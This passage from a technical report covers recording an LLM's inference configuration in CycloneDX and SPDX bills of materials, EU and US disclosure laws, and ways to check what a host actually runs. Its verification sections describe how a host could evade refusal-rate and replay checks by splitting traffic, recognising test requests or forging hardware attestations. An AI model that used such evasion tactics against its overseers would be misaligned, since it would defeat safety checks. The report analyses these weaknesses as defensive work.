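| Limits and stop rules | `model:hyperparameter:context_length` and `tokenizer:hyperparameter:eos_token` | The limit on reply length; stop strings |
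| System prompt | None | Its text and its hash |
| Sampler settings | None | Temperature, top-p, top-k and penalties |
| Reasoning effort | None | Mode, level and token budget |

The register reserves the namespace `cdx:ai-ml:prompt` for prompts, but the namespace is empty. The inference engine and the safeguards can appear in the file as components without registered names, but the engine's start options and the safeguards' strictness need them.

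Suppliers can still record a temperature in the register's official slot for unlisted settings, for example by writing `cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:_undefined:temperature` with the value "0.5". But the meaning of such entries is entirely up to the supplier. One company might write "temperature", another "temp" and another "sampling_temperature", and a program that compares their files would have to recognize all the variants.

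It is also unclear whether temperature is a hyperparameter. The register defines hyperparameters as settings that determine how a model is structured and loaded before any training or inference, which excludes values like temperature that can change with each request. But the guide calls the values in a generation_config file hyperparameters.

The guide and the register also differ on other details. In the register, `model:template:chat` can only be true or false, but the guide gives it the value "ChatML". A program that looks for components marked "true" would therefore miss a template declared according to the guide. The guide also uses `model:languages` where the register has `model:language`. The register itself is inconsistent, because it defines `model:tokenizer` as true or false but uses a class name as the value in an example. These are small errors in new documents, and the maintainers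 could correct them quickly. But a check of a file's structure won't detect the resulting mismatches, because the standard accepts any text in a property.

The next major version of CycloneDX may be an improvement. In an announcement from around September 2026, the project said it expected to release version 2.0 in the fall and to receive Ecma International's approval in December. The new version is meant to record AI agents' observed behaviour as well as their declared behaviour, such as which tools they may call and when they need human approval. The announcement doesn't mention chat templates, system prompts or sampler settings. The March guide says future revisions will add names, formats and defaults for model configuration parameters, but gives no date.

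The register is separate from the standard, so adding a dozen more names to it for the sampler, the system prompt, the reasoning mode and the safeguards would let suppliers declare a full configuration in version 1.7, without needing a new version.

### SPDX 3.0.1

SPDX groups its fields into profiles. In version 3.0.1, the AI profile describes a model or the software that contains it, and most of the profile's fields do not concern inference.

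| Field in the AI profile | Contents | Use for the inference configuration |
|---|---|---|
| `hyperparameter` | Name-value pairs for settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate | Could hold a temperature, but only by stretching the definition |
| `metric` | Name-value pairs for measured quality | Holds the result without its settings |
| `metricDecisionThreshold` | The threshold applied when calculating a metric | Could hold the score at which a classifier calls a reply unsafe |
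| `limitation` | Free text | Could restrict a result to the tested configuration |
| `safetyRiskAssessment` | One of four levels: serious, high, medium or low | None |
| `informationAboutApplication` | Free text on how the software uses the model, including preprocessing | Could describe the template and system prompt |
| `informationAboutTraining`, `modelDataPreprocessing` | Free text on training and on preparing data | None |
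| `typeOfModel`, `domain`, `autonomyType`, `modelExplainability`, `standardCompliance` | Classification and background | None |
| `energyConsumption`, `useSensitivePersonalInformation` | Energy use; whether personal data was involved | None |

The SPDX field `safetyRiskAssessment` is the most troubling because SPDX provides no place beside the risk level to state the conditions under which it applies. The levels come from the European Union's general method for assessing product risk, and a single level may be enough for a product such as a toaster. But a language model could be rated "low" because it was assessed with a safety prompt and an output filter, and it would keep that rating after a customer removed both. A careful supplier would have to state the conditions in `limitation`.

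The Build profile fits better, although its purpose is to describe how someone compiled a piece of software.

| Field in the Build profile | Contents | Possible use for a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| `buildType`, `buildId` | The kind of build and an identifier for this one | The kind of test and the run's number |
| `parameter` | Name-value pairs passed to the build | Sampler settings, token limit, reasoning effort |
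| `environment` | Name-value pairs for the surroundings of the build | Settings of the server |
| `configSourceUri`, `configSourceDigest`, `configSourceEntrypoint` | The location of a configuration file, its hash and the part used | The harness's configuration file |
| `buildStartTime`, `buildEndTime` | Start and end of the build | Date and time of the run |

An evaluator could describe a safety test as a build that takes a model, an engine and a template as inputs and produces a file of scored replies. The record would then have a place for nearly every entry in the minimum declaration. But other people's programs would process the record as a software build, and each evaluator would still choose their own names inside `parameter`.

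SPDX has a more natural solution for a model in service. The deployer saves all the resolved settings in one file, lists the file with its hash, and links it to the model through a `configures` relationship with the scope "runtime". A reader can then see which configuration applies to which model, and can use the hash to check whether the configuration has changed. SPDX does not standardize what the file contains, so agreeing on setting names remains a problem.

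### The G7 elements and the US baseline

Governments have begun to list what a bill of materials for AI should contain. On May 12, 2026, the G7's cybersecurity working group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it with partners from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

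The G7 elements include the model's hash, runtime environment and hyperparameters. The hash identifies the checkpoint, and a supplier could reasonably name the inference engine under the runtime environment. The list doesn't mention the chat template, the system prompt or the sampler settings. "Hyperparameters" may include temperature, depending on whose definition the supplier follows, as the disagreement within CycloneDX shows. The list is voluntary, so a supplier may also omit elements that are on it.

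CISA and its partners then revised their general SBOM baseline in July, raising the number of fields from 7 to 17. The baseline applies to AI systems, but Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that CISA held off on adding AI-specific fields and refers readers to the G7 document instead. According to TechInformed's *sbom guidance adds detail but no test for missing components*, the revision creates no new legal requirement.

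One of the baseline's general rules would still help with inference configurations. An SBOM must now cover every component, including those the product uses only indirectly. For a model server, that includes the numerical libraries the engine depends on, some of which affect rounding.

Authors must also distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. A tester of a hosted model may not know the provider's default top-p, while the provider knows its system prompt but keeps it confidential. An empty field doesn't show customers which is the case, so they can't tell whether they could ask for the information, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

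Hosted services change constantly, and a new SBOM for every change could create too much paperwork for suppliers and customers. CISA and its partners raise this problem in the baseline's discussion of cloud software and suggest automated snapshots. These seem workable for model servers, because the engine already has the resolved settings in memory when it starts.

### A worked ML-BOM

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples serves Qwen3.5-27B with vLLM. It overrides the temperature with 0.5, takes top-p and top-k from the developer's file, and runs version 3 of an output filter. The commit and hashes below are invented and shortened. A short ML-BOM in the style of CycloneDX 1.7 could look like this.

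```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:7c1e0d52-4b1a-4f0e-9a36-2f5d8b6c9e10",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-10-05T09:00:00Z",
    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "operations" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "name": "bank-assistant",
      "properties": [
        { "name": "bank:sampler:temperature", "value": "0.5" },
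        { "name": "bank:sampler:top_p", "value": "0.95" },
        { "name": "bank:sampler:top_k", "value": "20" }
      ]
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "model",
      "name": "Qwen/Qwen3.5-27B",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/Qwen/Qwen3.5-27B@4e8d...a912",
      "properties": [
        { "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:hyperparameter:quantization",
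          "value": "bf16" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "engine",
      "name": "vllm",
      "version": "0.19.0"
    },
    {
      "type": "file",
      "bom-ref": "template",
      "name": "chat-template",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b1f...e07c" }],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "cdx:ai-ml:model:template:chat", "value": "true" }
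      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "file",
      "bom-ref": "prompt",
      "name": "system-prompt",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "52c6...18bd" }],
      "properties": [
        { "name": "bank:role", "value": "system prompt" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "filter",
      "name": "output-filter",
      "version": "3",
      "properties": [
        { "name": "bank:safeguard:state", "value": "on" }
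      ]
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant",
      "dependsOn": ["model", "engine", "template", "prompt", "filter"] }
  ]
}
```

The phase "operations" means that the file describes a running system, not a plan. The bank invented every name that begins with `bank:`.

| Information | Where it is in the file | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Package URL with a commit | Standard field |
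| Number format of the weights | `quantization` property | Registered name |
| Engine and version | Name and version of a component | Standard fields |
| Chat template | Hash of a component, marked as a template | Standard field and registered name |
| System prompt | Hash of a component | Standard field; custom name for its role |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Properties of the assistant | Custom names |
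| Output filter | Name and version of a component | Standard fields |
| Whether the filter is on | Property of the filter | Custom name |

Identities and versions fit the standard fields because a bill of materials exists to record them, but values chosen when running the model need custom names. Another company's software could read the bank's engine version and template hash without preparation, but it would need the custom name to find the temperature.

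This declaration still lacks the engine's start options, the penalties, the stop strings, the token limit, the reasoning effort, and the source of each sampler value. It describes the server's settings, so it holds for every conversation only if the bank's application doesn't override them in its requests.

CycloneDX lets the bank put sensitive details, such as the text of a system prompt that an auditor needs, in a separate, linked file with its own access rules. A bill of materials can also carry a Traffic Light Protocol label, such as "clear", which allows anyone to share the document, or "red", which restricts it to named recipients.

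Software should generate such a file. OWASP's AIBOM Generator, for example, builds a CycloneDX file from a model's Hugging Face page and scores its completeness. A generator that reads only the public repository can find the checkpoint, the template and the developer's suggested settings, but not the bank's engine, system prompt or temperature override. A high score from such a tool therefore means that the model is described thoroughly, but the configuration may still be missing. A generator on the bank's server could add most of the missing details from the engine's reported settings and a recorded request.

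### Linking a safety result to the configuration

The bank now tests this configuration with 300 random requests and gets no unsafe replies, so it can claim the same bound of about 1% as in the earlier example. It could enter the figure as a metric in the model's modelCard, but anyone who copied the model component into another file would then copy the result without the system prompt and filter.

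A better place is a separate file of results that points to the configuration. Each CycloneDX file has a serial number and a version, and together they form an address called a BOM-Link. The address of the bank's assistant in the example is:

`urn:cdx:7c1e0d52-4b1a-4f0e-9a36-2f5d8b6c9e10/1#assistant`

The number after the slash is the version of the file. When the bank upgrades vLLM, it should raise the version to 2. The old test still refers to version 1, so a program can warn the bank that it is running a configuration without a safety result. The standard only recommends raising the version, so the results file should also contain a hash of the ML-BOM. The results are in a separate file because adding them to the ML-BOM would change the file they refer to.

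CycloneDX records such statements in an object called declarations, which can contain a claim, the evidence for it and a signature, as well as counter-claims and counter-evidence. The bank would give the 1% bound as the claim, the BOM-Link as its target, and the test record as evidence, including the harness, the judge model and the requests. If an outside tester later found unsafe replies in the same configuration, that finding could appear beside the bank's claim as counter-evidence.

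Each ML-BOM describes one configuration. For the wider claim discussed earlier, which covers five system prompts and six sampler settings, the bank would need 30 files and a claim that lists all 30 addresses. A script could produce the files in seconds, since they differ only in a hash and a few numbers.

### What an inventory can and can't support

The supplier decides what goes into an ML-BOM, and Ecma International's standard includes a note that it defines no way to enforce accuracy or completeness. The baseline from CISA and its partners adds a digital signature, but Help Net Security reports that fully verifying an SBOM's accuracy is beyond the baseline's scope. A signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the values in it, such as the temperature, are true.

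Inventories can also contain honest mistakes, and the March 2026 guide has several. It gives Qwen-7B a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, which doesn't contain the score. The writer seems to have put the margin around the confidence level, 95%, instead of the result. With about 14,000 questions, the interval should run from roughly 57.4 to 59.0. The guide also lists a communication library in the training stack as version 2.19.3 in one field and 2.29.2 in the next. It gives Qwen-7B's context length as 8,192 tokens in the model's properties and 32,768 in the text on its limitations.

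These errors do no harm in a teaching example, but a supplier in a hurry could make the same ones. In a structured record, a simple program could catch such errors by checking whether an interval contains its score or whether two version fields agree. This is much harder to do with the prose of a model card.

The more serious mistake would be to treat an accurate inventory as evidence of safety. Someone could write an ML-BOM with every hash correct for Llama 2-Chat with the least safe of Lyu and colleagues' five templates, and the model would be no safer. In *Software Transparency Is Changing*, Schleifer (2026) introduces an interview with SBOM pioneer Allan Friedman by saying, similarly, that knowing what a software product contains is only the beginning.

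Evidence of safety has to come from tests. The inventory identifies the configuration those tests apply to, in terms specific enough to be proved false. A supplier that declares only "default settings" can hardly be proved wrong, but if it declares a template hash, a customer who finds that the file on the server has a different hash can report a definite error. Showing that a hosted service runs the declared configuration is harder and requires other methods.

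Missing entries are also easier to detect in an inference configuration than in ordinary software. TechInformed complains in a headline that the new SBOM baseline has no test for missing components. Such a test is difficult because an outsider can't know how many libraries a product should contain. An inference configuration has only a few parts, and they are known in advance. If a format required a value, "unknown" or "withheld" for the temperature, the template hash and the state of the safeguards, a program could reject every file that left one out.

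## Legal duties to declare a configuration and ways to check it

Suppliers can leave the temperature out of an ML-BOM because neither main format requires it. The laws that come closest to requiring it are the European Union's AI Act, which has detailed documentation duties, and laws in California and New York that require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety reports. None of these laws mentions the chat template or the sampler settings. The AI Act does mention software versions, and a voluntary code that accompanies it includes the system prompt.

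### The AI Act's wording on software versions

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model or an AI system is the company that puts it on the market. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, and for high-risk AI systems, such as software that assesses creditworthiness. The bank's assistant is probably not high-risk if it only answers questions about accounts and loans. If the bank also used it to assess who should get a loan, the bank would be the provider of a high-risk system.

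Such a provider has to prepare the technical documentation listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. This includes "the versions of relevant software or firmware, and any requirements related to version updates". It also includes the intended hardware, the provider's changes to the system over its lifetime, and test logs with dated and signed reports. The bank would have to record its version of vLLM, which is clearly relevant software. Its system prompt, template and temperature probably fall under the annex's "design specifications", though the annex doesn't mention them. The documentation is for national authorities and notified bodies, the organizations that certify products.

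*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Article 53 (reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation) requires providers of general-purpose models to prepare two sets of documents. The first covers the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and providers must give it on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Annex XI lists its minimum contents. The second is for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and Annex XII lists its minimum contents.

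The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists versions of relevant software "related to the use" of the model, "where applicable", along with the maximum size of inputs and outputs. Annex XI doesn't mention software versions. For the most advanced models, it requires a detailed description of evaluation strategies and results. That description could include the engine and sampler settings, but Annex XI doesn't name them.

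The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, a template for meeting these duties, has a similar split. The field for required software and versions is only for downstream providers, while the field for evidence of a model's authenticity, such as a hash of the weights or the address of a hosted service, is only for the authorities. Under the form's minimum, neither group need receive both. The form has no field for the chat template, the system prompt or the sampler settings.

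The word "required" is also narrow. An open model that runs in both vLLM and llama.cpp requires neither, so a developer could fill in the form correctly without naming the engine used to produce its safety results.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Open models are exempt from both sets of documents if they have a free and open-source licence, public weights and public information on their architecture and use, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

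### The Model Report in the Code of Practice

A voluntary code goes further for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put such a model on the market. The report must include the system prompt, descriptions of every safety mitigation and of how the company ran and scored its evaluations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

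The system prompt appears in the part of the report on how the developer intends the model to behave. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, by the research group GovAI, describes that part as a "model spec", which also covers the model's principles and the topics it should refuse. The code doesn't explicitly require the evaluations to use the same prompt. A developer could supply the prompt of its public service and test the model with another, and the AI Office would have to find the difference in the description of the tests or in the samples. Five samples would be enough to show the template and the prompt if they contain the full rendered text, but samples with only the user's messages would show neither.

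The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, which it defines as giving consistent results with the same data, code and evaluation conditions. One suggested way to show this is to give the AI Office the evaluation code and details of the computing environment. An engineer would sensibly read "evaluation conditions" as including the temperature and the engine version, but the code doesn't explicitly mention either.

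The AI Office receives the full report, except for any redactions that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code gives downstream companies such as the bank no right to see the full report.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include items such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results,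 and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put all this in a model card or system card.

SB 53 doesn't name any part of the inference configuration, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knowingly presented results from a heavily filtered service as results for the bare model might break that rule, though this is an inference. The rule covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, so a misleading refusal rate for requests about self-harm would probably fall outside it.

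New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. This would have been the closest American law came to a duty to record the configuration, since nobody can replicate a test without the prompt and the settings. Amendments in 2026 replaced the replicable records with summaries of assessments, bringing the act close to California's.

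| Text | Who documents | For whom | Parts of the configuration it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex IV | Provider of a high-risk system | National authorities and notified bodies | Versions of software and firmware, update requirements, hardware |
| Annex XI | Provider of a general-purpose model | AI Office and national authorities, on request | None |
| Annex XII | Provider of a general-purpose model | Downstream providers | Versions of software related to the model's use; maximum input and output size |
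| Model Report | Signatories with systemic-risk models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | System prompt and safeguards |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | The public | None |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The public and a state office | None |

### An open model with a host's own template

Suppose a hosting company serves an open model with its own default temperature and a template it has edited, and the bank builds its assistant on that service.

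The host probably isn't the model's provider under the AI Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the change used more than a third of the original training compute, and editing a template uses none. So the host doesn't owe anyone the documents in Annexes XI and XII, and the exemption for open models may excuse the model's developer too. SB 53 doesn't cover the host, since it applies to companies that train frontier models. If the assistant only answers questions, no text in the table obliges anyone to tell the bank that the template has changed.

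If the bank uses the assistant to assess creditworthiness, however, it will need the engine's version for Annex IV from December 2027. The Digital Omnibus also reworded Article 25, so that the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tools or services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Those who release tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so vLLM's developers would not have to sign such an agreement, but a commercial host would. The article doesn't list the template or the sampler settings, so a careful bank would put both in the contract, along with a duty to announce changes.

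### A silent engine upgrade

Suppose a developer that sells access to its own closed model installs a new version of its inference engine and tells nobody. The weights and the model's name stay the same.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep its documentation up to date, which seems to include recording new versions of software "related to the use" of the model. But customers of a hosted service don't need to install an inference engine. The documentation form lets a developer write "N/A" for required hardware when it offers the model through an API, and a similar answer for software would be easy to defend. On that reading, the developer could upgrade the engine on its own servers without updating the documents.

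Under the code, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The European Commission's examples include further training, new tools and an increase in inference compute, but not an ordinary engine upgrade. If an upgrade is a deliberate change to the model and does call for an updated report, the developer must finish the new risk assessment before releasing the upgrade. Developers therefore have to judge whether an upgrade matters before they know whether they must report it, and without a test they could judge wrongly. Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, for example, came from changes that the company had not expected to harm the model's replies.

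SB 53's trigger is a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and a new inference engine running the same weights probably doesn't qualify. Annex IV is the clearest of these texts on this point because it covers software versions and relevant changes throughout a system's life. However, it binds the provider of the high-risk system, and a provider such as a bank can't record an upgrade it doesn't know about.

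### Who should retest

There is a good case for making the developer responsible. It has the harmful test requests, the expert staff and the original results, and it knows which template it used in safety training. One set of its tests can also serve thousands of customers. But the developer of an open model cannot control what hosts do with it and often does not know who they are. Holding developers responsible for every edited template would give them a reason to stop releasing weights.

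Hosts are the first to know when the inference engine changes, and they can delay an upgrade until a test has finished. But a host doesn't know what its customers' system prompts are for. It may also serve hundreds of models at low prices, and a duty to run a full safety test on each one after every upgrade could delay urgent security fixes.

The application builder is the only party that sees the final prompt and the actual users. But small builders often have no safety staff, and they can't retest after a change they can't see.

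A sensible division would make each company retest what its own change could affect and tell the next company in the chain about the change. The host would compare the old and new engines on a standard set of requests. The builder would run a final test with its own prompt and filters, because some faults appear only when an edited template is combined with a particular system prompt, and neither the developer nor the host would find them. The developer would publish the test requests, the reference results and the exact template for the others to compare against. The final test falls to the builder, often the weakest party, but it needn't be large. The bank's full retest in the earlier example took 9,000 replies, which a script can collect overnight.

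Contracts of this kind depend on the host's honesty and competence. A host may mistakenly believe that it runs the declared template.

### Comparing refusal rates

A regulator can check a configuration most simply by demanding the records. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can order companies it directly supervises to give access to their AI systems and to keep data, and it can fine them for incorrect answers. Customers and outside researchers can usually only use the service, so they have to check the configuration from the replies they get.

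Suppose an outsider sends one borderline request to a reference service that refuses it 5% of the time, and wants to know whether another host refuses it 10% of the time. For a test with 5% significance and 80% power (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference), the number of replies needed from each service is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85\,(0.0475+0.0900)}{0.05^2} \approx 430.$$

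With 430 replies from each service, the outsider would expect about 22 refusals from the reference and 43 from the host. The test works only if both services sample at random and neither returns stored copies of earlier replies.

| Comparison | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 5% against 10%, one request | 430 from each service |
| The same, with the reference rate already known to be 5% | 185 from the host |
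| The same as the first row, for 20 requests, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | 820 per request from each service |
| 5% against 6%, one request | 8,150 from each service |

The second row applies to open models. Anyone with the weights can run the reference thousands of times on their own hardware, so they need far fewer replies from the host. The third row is larger because 20 separate tests at 5% significance would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

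The last row shows how a host could avoid detection by changing the configuration for only some of its traffic. If it sent a fifth of its traffic to a changed configuration that refuses 10% of the time, its overall refusal rate would be 6%, and the outsider would need about 19 times as many replies to detect the change.

A pass doesn't show that the two services are the same, because the test covers only one request and misses even a true 5-point difference one time in five. If the test finds a difference, it doesn't identify the cause, which could be the template, the temperature, a hidden system prompt or different weights.

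### Comparing whole replies

Counting refusals throws away nearly everything in a reply. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the full text instead. A tester collects replies to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the replies are with a function $k$, which counts the positions at which two texts match. If $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the service and $z$ and $z'$ are replies from the trusted copy, the measure is

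$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)].$$

The measured difference between the service's replies and the copy's is zero when both sets come from the same distribution. It grows when replies resemble others from their own source more than those from the other source. To check whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the tester shuffles the labels "service" and "copy" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as large.

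The test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization, watermarks and fine-tuning, with an average of only 10 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the replies from 11 of them had a different distribution than replies from Meta's weights.

Those services and models are no longer current, but the method still works for any open model. It requires ordinary customer access and a trusted copy of the model to run. The tester also has to run that copy with the host's declared settings, because a host with an honest but undeclared default of top-p 0.95 could fail the test. A failure doesn't mean the service is less safe, since the wording of replies can change while refusals stay the same, as happened in Larsen's greedy runs.

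*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well users can check which model a host is running when the host is trying to cheat. Tests on text alone were poor at detecting quantization and hosts that swapped the model for only some requests. A host could also recognize a well-known benchmark and answer it with the right model. Log probabilities, which are the engine's scores for each token, gave much better evidence, but many services don't provide them.

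There is evidence that some API sellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to leading closed models. It found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers and audited three. Performance differed from the official service by up to 47%, safety behavior was unpredictable, and 45.83% of the fingerprint tests failed to confirm the advertised model. These are the least trustworthy kind of seller, so the figures shouldn't be applied to established hosts. They do mean that a safety result in a published paper may describe a different model from the one in its title.

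### Moonshot's test for hosts of Kimi K2

Developers can run the comparison themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open model Kimi K2, released a vendor verifier in September 2025 after hosts' versions of the model made mistakes in tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something. The verifier sends a fixed set of requests to a host and to Moonshot's official service, compares how often the model calls a tool on each, and counts calls that don't match the required format.

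In the first published results, which covered 2,000 requests, the official service made about 520 tool calls with no formatting errors. The outside hosts all said they were offering the same model. Several scored around 96% for similarity to the official service, but three scored between roughly 60% and 75%.

*Chasing 100% Accuracy* (2025), a post on vLLM's blog, traced such failures to the configuration. A contributor ran the verifier on Kimi K2 in vLLM and got only 218 successful tool calls from about 4,000 requests. The causes were unintentional errors, including a misreading of empty messages and a call to the template that left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After fixes to the template and the engine, the same test with the same weights gave 971 successful calls.

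Moonshot advises hosts on which engine versions to use, and a later version of the verifier also checks that a host enforces the required sampler settings. Anyone with an account at the host can run the verifier, which uses the official service as the trusted copy. This makes it cheaper than Gao and colleagues' test for people without large graphics cards.

The verifier measures tool calls, so it could pass a host whose template had weakened the model's refusals. It also treats the official service as correct, so it would miss any fault the host shares with that service. Hosts know the requests in advance and could prepare for them. They could also force replies into the right format, which would remove the formatting errors without fixing their cause.

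A developer could build a similar verifier for safety that sends harmful and harmless requests and compares the refusal rates with the developer's own. The developer should keep some of the requests private. Most of the resources would go to collecting samples of the sizes in the table above, because comparing refusal rates takes many more replies than detecting a broken template.

### Replaying tokens with the same seed

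All these comparisons take many queries because sampling is random, so even two correctly configured services can give different replies to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of that randomness. The host reveals the random seed behind each reply, and a verifier uses it to replay the reply token by token on a trusted copy of the model.

The method relies on a way of sampling in which the seed produces a random number $g_i$ for every token in the vocabulary. The engine then picks the token with the highest total:

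$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{u_i}{T} + g_i\right).$$

If the $g_i$ follow a Gumbel distribution, this gives exactly the softmax probabilities. But once the seed is known, only one token is correct, apart from near-ties.

In the earlier example, the refusal token has a logit of 2, the compliance token has a logit of 0, and the host declares a temperature of 1. Suppose the seed gives −0.3 for refusal and 1.2 for compliance.

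| Temperature actually used | Refusal total | Compliance total | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.2 | Refusal |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | Compliance |

If the host used a temperature of 2, its reply starts with the compliance token. The verifier, replaying at the declared temperature of 1, finds that this token scored 0.5 below the winning token, far more than rounding would normally explain. Without the seed, the verifier would see nothing unusual in this reply, because the model complies 11.9% of the time at a temperature of 1.

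One such gap could still occur by chance, so the verifier averages over many tokens. In the experiments, the method detected wrong sampler settings, simulated bugs and quantization. Within 300 output tokens, it separated 4-bit weights from the declared ones with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output gets a worse score than a sound one. A second version, in which the host also sends compressed fingerprints of the model's internal activations, reached the same level with two tokens.

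Three hundred tokens is about one long reply, compared with 430 replies for the refusal test. But the verifier needs more access. It must have the weights, the seed, the exact input and a matching implementation of the sampler, so only the developer or an auditor with the weights can check a closed model. The basic version requires no extra computation from the host. An auditor can also pick the replies to check after the host has sent them, which makes it hard for the host to behave well only during tests.

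A hidden system prompt would cause a large divergence because the trusted copy would be processing different text, but the verifier couldn't tell from the divergence alone what had been added. Replay also can't detect a fault that the trusted copy shares, or a filter that blocks a reply after the engine has finished. Its main limit is that it only checks whether the declared configuration produced the reply, so a host passes even if the declared template is the one that weakens refusals.

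### Signed attestation from secure hardware

Some processors can produce a signed statement of what software they are running, called an attestation. In a trusted execution environment, the hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's operator. When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded software, called a measurement. It then uses a key built into the chip to sign the measurement together with a random number from the customer, which prevents the host from reusing an old attestation. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected one.

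For a model server, the measurement could cover the engine, its start options, the chat template and a hash of the weights. An auditor could then compare these hashes with the ones in an ML-BOM. Sampler settings and system prompts arrive with each request, after the measurement, so the server would have to sign a record of them with every reply.

Nvidia's recent data-center cards support this. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that it slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%, and large models hardly at all. Apple uses a related design for its Private Cloud Compute service. It publishes its server software in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers that can prove they are running a listed version.

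Outsiders can check an attestation without the weights, so this is the only one of these methods that works for a closed model without trusting an auditor to rerun the model. But the host has to set it up, and a customer can't impose it. A measurement is also only a hash, so it is useful to a customer only if someone has published the matching software or an auditor has inspected that software.

The guarantee depends on the chip's keys staying secret. In 2025, TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract these keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, and then forge attestations. A host has physical access to its own servers, so attestation protects well against mistakes and against a dishonest employee without that access, but less well against a company determined to deceive.

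An attested engine can also have bugs. The compiler error behind Anthropic's approximate top-k fault would have been part of the measured software, so every wrong token would still have had a valid signature. If the host's output filter runs on another machine, the attestation doesn't show whether the filter was on, and the bank would still have to send test requests through the live service to find out.
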